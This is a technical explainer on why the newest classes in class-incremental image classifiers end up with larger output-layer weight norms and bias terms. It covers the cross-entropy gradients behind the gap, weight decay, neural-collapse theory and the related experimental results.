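# Weight and bias-term imbalance in the output layer of class-incremental classifiers, and the normalisation methods that correct it

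## What are class-incremental learning and the output layer?

Class-incremental learning is a form of machine learning in which one classifier learns successive groups of new classes and, after each group, has to sort inputs among all the classes seen so far. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an image classifier that learns birds and dogs first, then tigers and fish, then monkeys and sheep. After the third group, a test image may show any of the six animals, and the classifier is not told which pair the animal comes from.

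By then most of the bird and dog pictures are gone. A neural network trained in the ordinary way under these conditions assigns too many inputs to the newest classes, here monkeys and sheep. This is called recency bias. Part of the cause is usually in the network's last layer, the output layer, which has one vector of weights and one added constant for each class. After training, the newest classes tend to have longer vectors and larger constants than the earlier ones, and researchers have proposed many ways to even these out.

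*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2017) gave class-incremental learning its usual definition, which has three conditions. The algorithm must learn from a stream in which examples of different classes appear at different times. At any time, it must provide a competitive classifier for the classes seen so far. Its memory and computing needs must stay bounded, or grow very slowly, as classes accumulate. This last condition rules out the obvious solution of keeping every training image and retraining from scratch whenever a class arrives. Companies often do retrain from scratch, at large cost, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). This isn't always possible, since a robot may lack the storage and the law may forbid a hospital to keep patients' data.

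### Learning in steps

The standard protocol divides a dataset's classes into non-overlapping groups and trains in steps, one group per step. In each step, the new classes are those in the current group, and the old classes are those from all earlier steps. Full training data exist only for the new classes, so each new class is a majority class in that step's data. "Majority" refers to the number of images per class, so the term still applies after a few steps, when the old classes outnumber the new ones.

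Most benchmarks make the groups equal in size, or put half the classes into the first step and split the rest evenly. Real streams are less regular, with one or two new classes in one update and tens in the next. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* that existing methods lose accuracy when group sizes vary like this.

An easier setting, task-incremental learning, uses the same training sequence but tells the model at test time which group each example belongs to. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the example of a system that learns cats and dogs first and cows and horses later. Only a class-incremental learner has to tell a cat from a cow, and it must do so without ever having had the full data for both animals at the same time. The paper reports results on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small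 colour photographs in 100 classes, split into ten groups of ten. With plain sequential training and no remedy, final accuracy was 61.43% when the test supplied the group and 7.71% when it did not. Choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten, but that explains only part of the gap. A network trained on all the data at once scored 78.78% and 49.78% on the same two tests, so learning in sequence lowered accuracy by about 17 points when the group was supplied and 42 when it was not.

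When a network trains on something new, it rapidly loses what it had learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 were the first to demonstrate it. Before that, Geoffrey Hinton and others had guessed that the many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. The same network can learn both tasks if their data is interleaved during training, so lack of capacity is not the cause.

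Fine-tuning is the simplest procedure for class-incremental learning and the usual baseline. At each step, one adds output units for the new classes, starts from the previous step's parameters, and trains on the current step's data. In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, and accuracy over all classes seen so far fell from 80.7% after the first step to 7.9% after the tenth. Rebuffi's group found that a network fine-tuned in this way predicts only classes from the last group. With ten classes per step, such a network can score at most 10% on a test with 100 equally common classes, so 7.9% is close to the maximum.

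Many methods therefore keep exemplars, a few stored training examples of the old classes that the network sees again while it learns new ones. For CIFAR-100, Rebuffi and colleagues fixed the total at K = 2,000 images and shared them equally, so that each of t classes keeps K/t images and every new group of classes reduces the number kept for each old class. The alternative is to store a fixed number per class and let the memory grow. Rebuffi and colleagues picked the images whose average feature vector comes closest to the class average. This choice may not matter much, since Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, saw only slight differences between this method and random selection. Keeping exemplars at all helps a great deal. In the ten-step experiment of Masana and colleagues, fine-tuning ended at 37.9% accuracy with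 2,000 exemplars and 7.9% without them.

That is still far below the 80.7% of the first step. The same survey distinguishes four causes of forgetting. First, the weights used for the old classes change. Second, this changes the network's internal activations for a given input. Third, classes from different steps are never trained together, so the network may never learn features that separate, for example, a cat from a cow. Fourth, the scores of separately learned groups may not be comparable, which usually favours the most recent group. An imbalance in the output layer affects how comparable the scores are, but correcting it does not restore features that the network has lost or never learned.

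### How the output layer scores a class

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor comprises all layers before the last, and turns an input x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). The output layer holds a weight vector w_c and a bias term b_c for each class c. (Recency bias is a pattern of wrong predictions; the bias term is just an added constant.) The score of a class, its logit, is

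o_c = w_c·φ(x) + b_c

and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

During training, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(o_c) / Σ_j exp(o_j), where the sum runs over all classes seen so far. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which equals −log p_y for an example with true class y. The loss is near zero when p_y is near one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Because the denominator includes the logits of all classes, training can lower the loss by raising the logit of the true class or by lowering the logits of the others.

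Many methods add a second loss, knowledge distillation, which increases as the new network's outputs for the old classes diverge from those of the previous step's network on the same input. This loss helps keep the old classes distinct from one another, but Zhao and colleagues found that it does not correct the network's tendency to over-predict new classes.

The product w_c·φ(x) mixes two things that are better kept apart. Lesort, George and Rish (2022), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, separate them:

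o_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖φ(x)‖ cos θ_c + b_c

The double bars stand for the length of a vector (its Euclidean norm), and θ_c is the angle between class c's weight vector and the feature vector. An input has only one feature vector, so ‖φ(x)‖ is the same for every class. One class can therefore outscore another because its weight vector lies at a smaller angle to the feature vector, because its weight vector is longer, or because its bias term is larger.

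Only the angle depends on what the image shows, since the weight norm and the bias term are constants for each class. Feature drift also does its harm through the angle. Further training of the feature extractor can move an old image's feature vector so that it points away from the weight vector of its own class, and adjusting norms or bias terms does not correct the angle.

Weight norms and bias terms can change a prediction even when the image and all the vector directions stay the same. In an invented example, an image of an old class has a feature vector of length 10, whose cosine is 0.6 with the weight vector of the correct class and 0.5 with that of a new class. If both weight norms are 1 and both bias terms are 0, the logits are 6 and 5, and the prediction is correct. If the weight norm of the new class is 1.3 instead, its logit rises to 6.5 and the prediction is wrong. Keeping that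 norm at 1 and setting the new class's bias term to 1.5 would have the same effect.

With bias terms at zero, the new class has the higher logit whenever the ratio of its weight norm to the old class's exceeds the ratio of the old class's cosine to its own, which is 1.2 here. The length of the feature vector scales both logits equally, so it does not affect which is higher. A bias term adds a fixed amount to a logit, so it has more influence on the prediction when the feature vector is short and the logits are close together.

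Suppose next that all the new classes share the advantage. If each of their bias terms rises by β, the probability of any new class relative to any old class grows by a factor of exp(β) for every input, or about 2.7 when β = 1. If instead each new weight norm grows by a factor of s, with s above 1, every new logit (bias term aside) becomes s times as large. This raises the positive logits, and the highest logits are usually positive. Either way, the order within each group of classes stays the same, and predictions can change only from an old class to a new one. Accuracy can therefore only rise on the new classes and only fall on the old ones. Late in a sequence, when old classes make up most of the test, this usually lowers overall accuracy.

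A larger weight norm does not always produce a larger logit. Zhao and colleagues point out that the common ReLU activation makes every entry of the feature vector zero or positive. Negative entries in a weight vector then increase its norm but lower the logit, so a class with a long weight vector can still score low. Analyses often leave out the bias term. Zhou and colleagues omit it from their formulas for simplicity, and Zhao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their experiments.

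### A running example: CIFAR-100 in five steps

Zhao's group measured all of this on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training and 100 test images per class. The classes arrive in five steps of 20, and the memory holds 2,000 exemplars in all.

| Step | Classes seen | Training images per old class | Training images per new class | Test images, old / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | none | 500 | 0 / 2,000 |
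| 2 | 40 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 / 2,000 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 500 | 4,000 / 2,000 |
| 4 | 80 | 33 | 500 | 6,000 / 2,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 25 | 500 | 8,000 / 2,000 |

At the last step, each new class has 20 times as many training images as each old class. The new classes account for 10,000 of the 12,000 training images but 2,000 of the 10,000 test images.

After each step, researchers measure accuracy on test images from all classes seen so far. With exemplars and cross-entropy alone, Zhao and colleagues got 83.5%, 70.7%, 58.2%, 49.2% and 43.3%, the last of which is the last-step accuracy. Some of this decline would occur without any forgetting, because 100 classes are harder to tell apart than 20. It is fairer to compare the last-step accuracy with the 70.1% reached by a network trained on all the data for all 100 classes.

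Average accuracy is defined less consistently. Rebuffi and colleagues take the mean over all steps, which here gives 61.0%. *End-to-End Incremental Learning* (2018) leaves out the first step because nothing incremental has happened yet. Zhao's group do the same and report 55.3% for the same run. The choice of convention therefore changes the result by almost six points, more than the margin between many competing methods. Masana and colleagues use the term for the mean accuracy over groups of classes at a single step, which equals the overall accuracy at that step when the groups are the same size.

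None of these figures shows which classes the misclassified images are assigned to. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues compare a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second with one that does the reverse. Both have the same average accuracy, although they fail on different tasks. It therefore also helps to check whether the predictions are balanced, meaning that the classifier predicts each class about equally often on a test set with the same number of images per class. In the running example, each class should get about 100 of the 10,000 predictions, and the 20 new classes about 2,000 in total. Zhao's network, trained with cross-entropy alone, assigned at least 5,713 images to the new classes, of which 1,686 were correctly classified and 4,027 belonged to old classes.

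A balanced classifier is not necessarily accurate, since one that guesses at random among 100 classes is balanced but scores 1%. According to *SPARS* (2026), a paper on continual learning, an imbalance can favour old or new classes, but it more often favours new ones. Rebuffi and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-100 in ten steps. When they froze the feature extractor after the first group of classes, the network preferred classes from that group. Their own method ignores the output layer at test time and assigns an image to the class whose exemplars have the nearest average feature vector. Its predictions were spread almost evenly over all 100 classes.

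## Which classes end up with the larger weights and bias terms?

In standard class-incremental training, the new classes end up with longer weight vectors and larger bias terms than the old ones. The classes with the most images in the current step usually get the larger values, and those are the new classes. This happens even though every old class was once a majority class and the network still carries the weights from that time.

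The idea that majority classes get longer weight vectors comes from research on long-tailed data, where a few classes have most of the images and the network trains on all classes at once. *BBN* (2019) plots the weight norms for a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which the largest class has 50 times as many images as the smallest. After ordinary cross-entropy training, larger classes have larger norms. *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) also reports generally larger norms for majority classes.

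Applying this rule to a sequence of steps requires deciding which images to count. In the five-step CIFAR-100 example, if every reuse of an exemplar counts, a class from step 1 has contributed 708 images by the end and a class from step 5 has contributed 500. The rule would then predict slightly longer weights for the oldest classes. If only the images in step 5 count, a class from step 1 has 25 and a class from step 5 has 500, so the rule predicts much longer weights for the newest classes. The measurements match the prediction based on the current step.

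### Measured norms and bias terms

Zhao and colleagues computed the norm of every weight vector after each step of that example. After step 1, when all 20 classes had the same amount of data, the norms were roughly equal. After each of the four later steps, the 20 newest classes had much longer vectors than the older ones, even though the new vectors started from random weights and the older ones were already trained. The experiment gives no information about bias terms because Zhao's group fixed them at zero.

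Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, trained a network on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then added the other 50 in a single step, using a reimplementation of iCaRL, the method of Rebuffi and colleagues. Their plots show that the weight norms and bias terms were both "significantly higher" for the new classes, even though the old classes had already gone through a complete, balanced training. iCaRL does not use the output layer at test time but still trains it, so the imbalance appears there too.

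Masana and colleagues made a similar plot for iCaRL with 2,000 exemplars on CIFAR-100, ordered by step, and again found higher norms and bias terms for the last steps. They attribute this to the shortage of old examples.

Lesort and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five steps of two classes and trained without replay. After the last step, its two new classes, numbered 8 and 9, had noticeably larger weight norms and bias terms than the others. Comparing the bias terms before and after that step showed that the change was mainly in classes 6 and 7, the new classes of the previous step. So the gap in bias terms seems to have opened largely because training lowered the bias terms of classes 6 and 7. This is weaker evidence about networks trained from scratch, since most experiments in the paper use a frozen, pretrained feature extractor.

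The bias terms may matter less than the weight norms. When Zhao's group included bias terms in an experiment on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the accuracy of their corrected classifier changed only slightly. But the correction multiplied the new classes' bias terms by the same factor as their weights, so the experiment does not show how much uncorrected bias terms would have reduced accuracy.

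The gap is in the same direction in all of these plots. Its typical size is hard to state because the plots come from small images and at most 100 classes, and the papers describe the gap in words such as "much larger" rather than as a ratio. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019), which uses the same five-step sequence as Zhao's group, also attributes the tilt towards the newest 20 classes to the shortage of exemplars.

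### Do the weights grow from session to session?

If the new classes have longer weights than the old ones after every step, each group's weights might also end up longer than the previous group's. Xiang, Tan and colleagues (2021) conjectured this in *Coarse-To-Fine Incremental Few-Shot Learning*. In their setting, a network first learns coarse labels such as "dog" from plentiful data. In later sessions it learns finer labels such as "basenji" from a handful of images per class, without keeping any old images. They plotted the weight norms on CIFAR-100, with ten new classes per session and five images per class, and saw them grow.

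Let W⁽ᵗ⁾ be the matrix of weight vectors for the classes that are new in session t. The conjecture is that

‖W⁽ᵗ⁾‖_F > ‖W⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾‖_F for every session t ≥ 1,

provided that training has converged and one ignores outliers. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It rises with the number of classes as well as with the length of their vectors, so it is a fair comparison only between sessions with equally many new classes.

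The argument starts from a single training update on an example of class c, with learning rate α. For the same example, the update changes the logits by

- +α(1 − p_c)‖φ(x)‖² for the correct class c
- −αp_i‖φ(x)‖² for every other class i

In a later session without stored images, an old class is never the correct one, so every update lowers its logit and raises only those of new classes. Xiang's group conclude that the weights of old classes tend to become smaller than those of new classes, and that the weights grow piecewise as each session trains to a low loss.

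This falls short of a proof, and Xiang and colleagues call it an analysis. One gap lies between a lower logit and a shorter vector. The update subtracts αp_iφ(x) from the weight vector of class i, which changes its squared norm by

−2αp_i o_i + α²p_i²‖φ(x)‖²

where o_i is the logit before the update and the bias term is zero. With a small learning rate the first part dominates. The vector gets shorter as long as the logit is positive, but once the logit is negative, further updates make it longer. By then p_i is usually close to zero and the effect is small, so the conclusion probably holds in most cases, but it doesn't follow from the signs of the logit changes alone.

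The other, more serious gap is that the argument compares old and new classes at the same moment, after the old ones have gone through a session of decreases. This explains why the newest group has the longest weight vectors, but not why the classes of session 5 should finish with longer vectors than the classes of session 4 had at the end of session 4, which is what growth over time would mean in the strict sense. The measurements by Zhao, Hou and Masana support the first claim but do not settle the second.

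Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) provide some indirect evidence for growth in *Heads collapse, features stay*. They trained on CIFAR-100 in ten steps and measured each class's average feature vector from the centre of all classes. These vectors grew longer with each step when new classes kept arriving, but their length stayed stable when the set of classes was fixed. The evidence is indirect because they measured features rather than weights, although the two tend to line up in long training.

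Lanzillotta's group traced the growth to standard random initialisation, which gives new weights much lower norms than those trained in earlier steps. When they scaled the new weights at the start of each step to match the average norm of the old ones, the growth stopped. Final accuracy and forgetting hardly changed, so the growth seems to have done little harm in their experiments.

### When the old classes keep the longer weights

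Because of how the weights are initialised, the old classes start every step with longer weight vectors than the new classes. The order normally reverses during the step, but it may not if the step is short or the new classes have very few images.

In *Better Generalized Few-Shot Learning Even Without Base Data*, Kim and Choi (2022) trained a network on many classes with plentiful data, froze the feature extractor, and then trained only the output layer on a few images of new classes, with no images of the old ones. On tiered-ImageNet, a benchmark of 608 ImageNet classes, the entries of the old classes' weight vectors had a larger standard deviation than those of the new classes, and Kim and Choi infer that the old weight norms were larger too. This is the reverse of what the image counts in the current step would predict, since only the new classes had any data in that step.

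That inference needs a little care. For a weight vector with d entries, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

‖w‖² = d(σ² + μ²)

so the norm is proportional to the standard deviation only if the mean is zero. The old classes had a mean close to zero, but the new classes had a clearly positive one. The old norms are therefore larger only if the difference in σ² exceeds the μ² of the new classes. Kim and Choi state their proposition for weights with zero mean, which leaves this condition open.

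Even so, the network assigned far too many images to the new classes. Kim and Choi attribute this to the positive mean. Their ReLU features are never negative. Splitting each new weight vector into its mean and the remainder gives

w_c·φ(x) = μ_c Σ_j φ_j(x) + (w_c − μ_c)·φ(x)

where μ_c is subtracted from every entry. The first part raises the logit for every input, whatever the image shows. It works much like a bias term that is larger for inputs with stronger activations. A class can therefore have the shorter weight vector and still win too often.

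They tested this on mini-ImageNet, a smaller benchmark of 100 classes. The table shows percentage accuracy on old and new classes, with one or five training images per new class.

| Output layer | One image: old / new | Five images: old / new |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 47.28 / 60.34 | 38.44 / 79.97 |
| Mean of new weights held at zero during training | 75.11 / 36.19 | 68.91 / 73.13 |
| The same, with old weights then rescaled to the standard deviation of the new | 73.95 / 40.86 | 68.71 / 73.49 |

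Holding the mean at zero accounts for nearly all of the change. With one image per class, it leaves the new classes at 36% accuracy, and shrinking the old weights then moves almost five points back to the new classes, as expected if the old weights had been too long. With five images per class, shrinking the old weights does almost nothing. This fits the idea that the gap in length between old and new weights narrows as the new classes get more data, though new classes learned from a single image are also harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to weight norms.

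In this case, a correction that makes the norms equal would lengthen the new weights relative to the old ones. Kim and Choi point out that this would strengthen the preference for new classes.

Few images per class do not always produce this reversal. Xiang and colleagues also started with a large first session and continued with few-shot sessions without old data, yet their new classes had the larger norms. A likely reason is that every new class in their setting is a subclass of an old one. An image of a basenji initially gets a high probability for "dog", so p_i is large for the old class and the updates reduce its weights strongly. Kim and Choi's old classes had little to do with the new images and got low probabilities on them, so their weights barely changed. The number of sessions may also matter, since Xiang's group ran a series of them and Kim and Choi's measurement covers a single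 step. No experiment separates these two explanations.

*Enhancing Generalized Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation via Effective Knowledge Transfer* (2024) reports another exception, in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image. After training on a few images, the weights of the new classes had a larger variance than those of the old classes, and the paper links this to a preference for new classes. A few images contain many thousands of labelled pixels, which may have given the new classes enough data for the variance of their weights to exceed that of the old.

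### When old classes have more data in the current step

The other way to reverse the order would be to give the old classes more training images per class than the new ones in the current step. This is possible only if exemplars are stored and the new classes have fewer than m images each, where m is the number of exemplars kept per class.

In *Long-Tailed Class Incremental Learning*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) built streams in which old classes can have more images in the current step than new ones. Their "ordered" stream presents the classes from most to least frequent, with half of them in the first step. In the main setting, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, and the memory holds 20 exemplars per class. If the largest class in CIFAR-100 keeps its full 500 images, the class size drops below 20 at about the seventieth class. From there on, most old classes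 have more images in the current step than the classes being learned, so the rule from long-tailed data predicts longer weight vectors for the old classes.

Nobody appears to have published the raw weight norms for such a stream, so this prediction is untested. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained scaling factors to multiply each class's logit. The factors were larger for the later classes with little data, which is consistent with those classes having weights that were too small. But the factors were also larger for the new classes in their ordinary stream, where new classes have the most data. They were also trained on top of the method of Hou and colleagues, whose output layer scores classes by angle and ignores the weight norms, so they don't show which weights were longer.

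*Gradient Reweighting* (He, 2024) measured gradients in a related setting, with three steps of five classes each on a long-tailed subset of ImageNet and 20 exemplars per class. Classes with more images tended to receive larger gradients, and the paper argues that this biases the weight norms towards classes that are "instance-rich or newly learned". When the old classes have more images, those two descriptions refer to different classes. The size of a gradient also shows only how far a weight vector moves in an update, not whether it gets longer.

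In all these cases, the imbalance depends on each class's share of the training batches, which can differ from its share of the stored data. Most methods draw batches from the new data and the exemplars together, as Masana and colleagues note, so the new classes dominate each batch. Lanzillotta and colleagues instead gave every step's classes an equal share of each batch, repeating the few stored images as often as necessary. On the training data, the average feature vectors of old and new classes then became equal in length and symmetrically arranged, and the weight vectors aligned with them. This implies that old and new classes had roughly equal weight norms, even though the memory held only 5% of the old data.

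## Why do the weights of old and new classes grow apart?

The gap comes from the cross-entropy loss, under which each training image raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of all other classes. In the last step of the running example, 10,000 of the 12,000 training images belong to new classes, so new classes get most of the increases and old classes get mostly decreases. The network in effect learns how common each class is in its training data, but the test data have a different mix of classes.

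### What a single image does to the output layer

Let y_c be 1 if c is the true class of image x, and 0 for every other class. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit o_c gives p_c − y_c. Since o_c = w_c·φ(x) + b_c, the gradients in the output layer are

- (p_c − y_c)φ(x) for the weight vector w_c
- p_c − y_c for the bias term b_c

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate α, from each parameter. This adds α(1 − p_c)φ(x) to the true class's weight vector and α(1 − p_c) to its bias term. It subtracts αp_cφ(x) from the weight vector of every other class and αp_c from its bias term. We call the additions a pull and the subtractions pushes.

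Because the probabilities sum to one, an update of this kind lowers the scores of the wrong classes by the same total amount as it raises the score of the right one. It leaves the sum of the bias terms and the sum of the weight vectors unchanged, so some classes can gain only if others lose.

Several papers explain recency bias from the signs of these gradients. Xiang's group does so for training without stored images, while *SS-IL* (Ahn, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) and the survey *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) do so for training with exemplars, where images of new classes far outnumber those of old ones. The signs are right, but they don't fully explain the bias. In a balanced dataset with 100 classes, each class is a wrong class for 99 of every 100 images, yet none falls behind, because the one large pull makes up for the 99 small pushes. The bias depends on whether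 pulls and pushes cancel over the whole dataset.

### The worked example

The average gradient on a class's bias term over all training images is the average probability the network gives that class minus the class's share of the images. Suppose the network gives each of the 100 classes a probability of 0.01 on every image at the start of the last step.

| | Each new class | Each old class |
|---|---|---|
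| Training images | 500 | 25 |
| Share of the 12,000 images | 0.0417 | 0.0021 |
| Average starting probability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean gradient on the bias term | −0.0317 | +0.0079 |
| Number of classes | 20 | 80 |
| Total over these classes | −0.633 | +0.633 |

The bias terms of the 20 new classes rise and those of the 80 old classes fall. The total rise equals the total fall, so a new class's bias term changes four times as fast as an old one's.

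The bias terms stop moving when the average probability of each class equals its share of the images. A model that had only bias terms, and so gave the same answer for every image, would settle at probabilities of 0.0417 for a new class and 0.0021 for an old one. The ratio is 20, so the bias terms would differ by ln 20, or about 3.0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first update opens the gap by about 0.004. At that rate, the gap would reach 3.0 after about 760 updates, or eight passes through the data in batches of 128. It takes longer because the gradients shrink as the gap grows.

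A real network also uses the image, but a similar result holds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an image is proportional to how typical the image is of that class, multiplied by how common the class is. A network that predicts its training data as well as possible therefore multiplies the odds of each new class over each old one by 20, on top of the evidence in the image. If an image looks equally like a bird (old) and a monkey (new), such a network favours monkey at odds of 20 to 1, although the odds should be even on a balanced test set.

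The table simplifies by assuming uniform starting probabilities. A network that has just finished step 4 has never trained on the new classes, so it gives nearly all its probability to the 80 old ones. Each old class then starts with an average probability of about 0.0125, and the mean gradient on its bias term is about +0.0104 instead of +0.0079. The gradient for a new class is close to −0.0417. The gap therefore opens faster at the start of a real step than in the table. Old classes that resemble a new class are pushed down hardest, as "dog" was by images of basenjis.

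Knowledge distillation does little to stop this. In its common form, it uses probabilities computed over the old classes only, so its gradients on the old-class logits sum to zero. It can therefore move probability from one old class to another but cannot raise the old classes as a group above the new ones.

Distillation can also pass an earlier imbalance on to the new network. Ahn et al. trained on ImageNet in ten steps of 100 classes with 10,000 exemplars, using cross-entropy and distillation together. When they gave the previous network images from the next step, whose classes it had not learned, it assigned most of them to the most recent group of old classes. Distillation uses these predictions as targets, so the new network learns the same preference.

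### From bias terms to weight vectors

The same arithmetic applies to weight vectors, except that each pull or push is multiplied by the image's feature vector. If all classes had the same average feature vector m, the mean gradients in the table would become −0.0317m for a new class and +0.0079m for an old one. Classes differ in their features, which allows the network to tell them apart, but the part that all feature vectors have in common works like an extra bias term.

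With ReLU features this common part is large, because no entry of a feature vector is negative. A push from image x subtracts αp_cφ(x) from the weight vector of class c. For any other image x′, the logit of class c then changes by

−αp_c φ(x)·φ(x′)

The dot product of two vectors without negative entries cannot be negative, so this change never increases the logit. Each monkey image therefore lowers the logit for "bird" on every image that shares at least one active feature with it, including pictures of birds. If the features could be negative, a monkey image would lower the bird logit on some images and raise it on others.

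The length of the weight vector changes less regularly. As the squared norm showed in the case of Xiang and colleagues, a push shortens the vector only while its dot product with the feature vector is positive. An invented two-dimensional example shows how differently the length and the logit can change. The weight vector of an old class starts at (2, 1), images of new classes have the feature vector (1, 1), and images of the old class have (2, 0).

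| Total subtracted | Weight vector | Norm | Logit on new-class images | Logit on its own images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.5 × (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 × (1, 1) | (−1, −2) | 2.24 | −3 | −2 |

Both logits fall steadily, while the norm falls and then returns to its starting value. In the last row, the classifier no longer assigns any of the old class's images to that class, even though the class's weight norm is the same as at the start. Training rarely goes that far, but the norm is still only an indirect measure of how the updates have changed the scores.

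The length of a new class's weight vector is easier to predict. The vector starts short and random, and the pulls add feature vectors that resemble one another. Once the class has a positive logit on its own images, every further pull makes the vector longer. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) reports that the weights of old classes continually decrease while those of new classes continually increase. This fits the early part of a step. Both changes slow down later, as the network classifies most of its training images correctly and the factors 1 − p_c and p_c become small.

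### The effect of weight decay

Most training also uses weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖w_c‖² to the loss for each class and so shrinks every weight vector slightly at each update. Weight decay treats all classes alike, but a class needs pulls to replace what it loses. Setting the total gradient to zero shows where the vector ends up, with N as the number of training images:

λw_c = (1/N) [ Σ (1 − p_c)φ(x) over images of class c − Σ p_cφ(x) over all other images ]

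After sufficiently long training, a weight vector is thus a sum of feature vectors, each weighted by the remaining error on its image. A new class has 500 images contributing to this sum, while an old class has 25. The old class began the step with a vector built from 500 images, but weight decay gradually removes whatever the 25 exemplars cannot maintain.

If the method stores no exemplars, the first sum is empty for every old class. With ReLU features, the old classes' weight vectors then end up with no positive entries.

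How quickly this happens depends on the training settings. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a vector that receives no gradient loses about 40% of its length in 10,000 updates. With the usual momentum of 0.9, which makes each step effectively ten times larger, it loses more than 99%. In practice the learning rate falls during training, so the actual loss is smaller.

The formula also suggests why the weight norms of new and old classes don't differ by a factor of 20. The network fits a rare class less well, so each image of that class keeps a larger error and contributes more to the weights.

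### What theory predicts for the norms

Theoretical work on how long the weight vectors should be uses a simplified network, the unconstrained features model, in which training can place each image's feature vector anywhere, subject only to a penalty on length. The justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any features. If every class has the same number of images, all images of a class end up with the same feature vector in this model, and the weight vectors are equally long and spread as far apart as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho had observed this pattern in real networks and named it neural collapse.

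Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, worked out what happens with unequal classes when the penalty on length goes to zero. If half of the k classes have R times as many images as the other half, then

‖w_maj‖² / ‖w_min‖² = [(1 − 2/k)√R + s] / [(1 − 2/k) + s], with s = √((R + 1)/2) / k

where w_maj and w_min are the weight vectors of a majority and a minority class. The norms are equal only if the data are balanced or there are just two classes. With 100 classes and R = 20, the majority vectors come out about 2.1 times as long. The running example has 20 majority classes instead of 50, but applying the same theorem to this split also gives about 2.1.

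With this many classes, the angles barely change. The cosine between two minority weight vectors rises from −0.010 with balanced data to 0.012 with imbalanced data, so they remain almost perpendicular. In this model, the imbalance appears almost entirely in the vectors' lengths.

Majority classes have longer weight vectors, but their feature vectors are only about half as long as those of minority classes. The two differences cancel, so every training image ends up with the same margin between the logit of its own class and the others, however unequal the classes are. The longer weight vectors therefore do not make the network misclassify the rare images it has trained on. They presumably do harm on test images of rare classes, whose feature vectors may not be lengthened in the same way.

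Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, added two realistic conditions, non-negative feature vectors and a fixed amount of decay. They proved that a class with more images never has a shorter weight vector than a class with fewer, and that all the weight vectors sum to zero. With the image counts of the running example and the decay settings from their CIFAR-100 experiment, their formula for the lengths gives new classes weight vectors about 2.3 times as long as those of old classes.

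In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted that when large classes have more than a certain multiple of the images in small classes, all the small classes end up with the same weight vector. The network then gives all the small classes the same probability on every image. The researchers named this minority collapse and confirmed it on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

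In one experiment, the minority classes kept the same five or six training images each while the majority classes grew. Test accuracy on the minority classes dropped once the majority classes were 1,000 times larger. If this happened to old classes, it would be worse than recency bias, because the network could no longer tell them from one another.

Collapse is unlikely in the running example. Under the formula of Dang and colleagues, with the same decay settings as before, classes would collapse only if they had fewer than one image each. Classes with 25 images would collapse only if the decay coefficients for weights and features were both about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Ordinary training has no separate decay on features, so the threshold does not apply to it directly.

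Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, included bias terms and proved that classes with the same number of images get the same bias term. They also argue that the effect of a given imbalance ratio shrinks as all classes grow. This matters little for old classes in class-incremental learning, because they have few exemplars and often fewer with each step.

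These results support the measured direction of the gap, but two of their assumptions do not fit class-incremental learning well. The proofs need at least about as many feature dimensions as classes. ResNet-32, the usual network for CIFAR-100, has 64 feature dimensions for 100 classes, and Dang's group name this case as an open problem. The proofs also describe the optimal solution for a fixed dataset, which does not depend on where training started. Under the theory, a class from step 1 and a class from step 4 with 25 exemplars each should therefore end step 5 with equal weight norms and equal bias terms.

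### Why order matters as well as counts

In practice, old classes with equal numbers of exemplars do not perform equally well. *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023) distinguished two sources of unequal gradients, the class counts in the data and the incremental training itself. It summed the positive and negative gradients for each class separately, starting from the step that introduced the class. Classes with a larger imbalance between the two sums had lower test accuracy.

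Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, base a full account of recency bias on the order of the images. They argue that explaining the bias only by class counts in the current step oversimplifies it. Two old classes may have the same number of exemplars now, but if one had most of its images in step 1 and the other in step 4, the first has gone through a much longer run of pushes.

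They measure this with a quantity they call temporal positive supervision strength. Suppose that training images arrive one at a time, and let a_k[n] be +1 if image n belongs to class k and −1 if it does not. After N images, the strength of class k is

Q_k[N] = Σ γ^(N−n) a_k[n], summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

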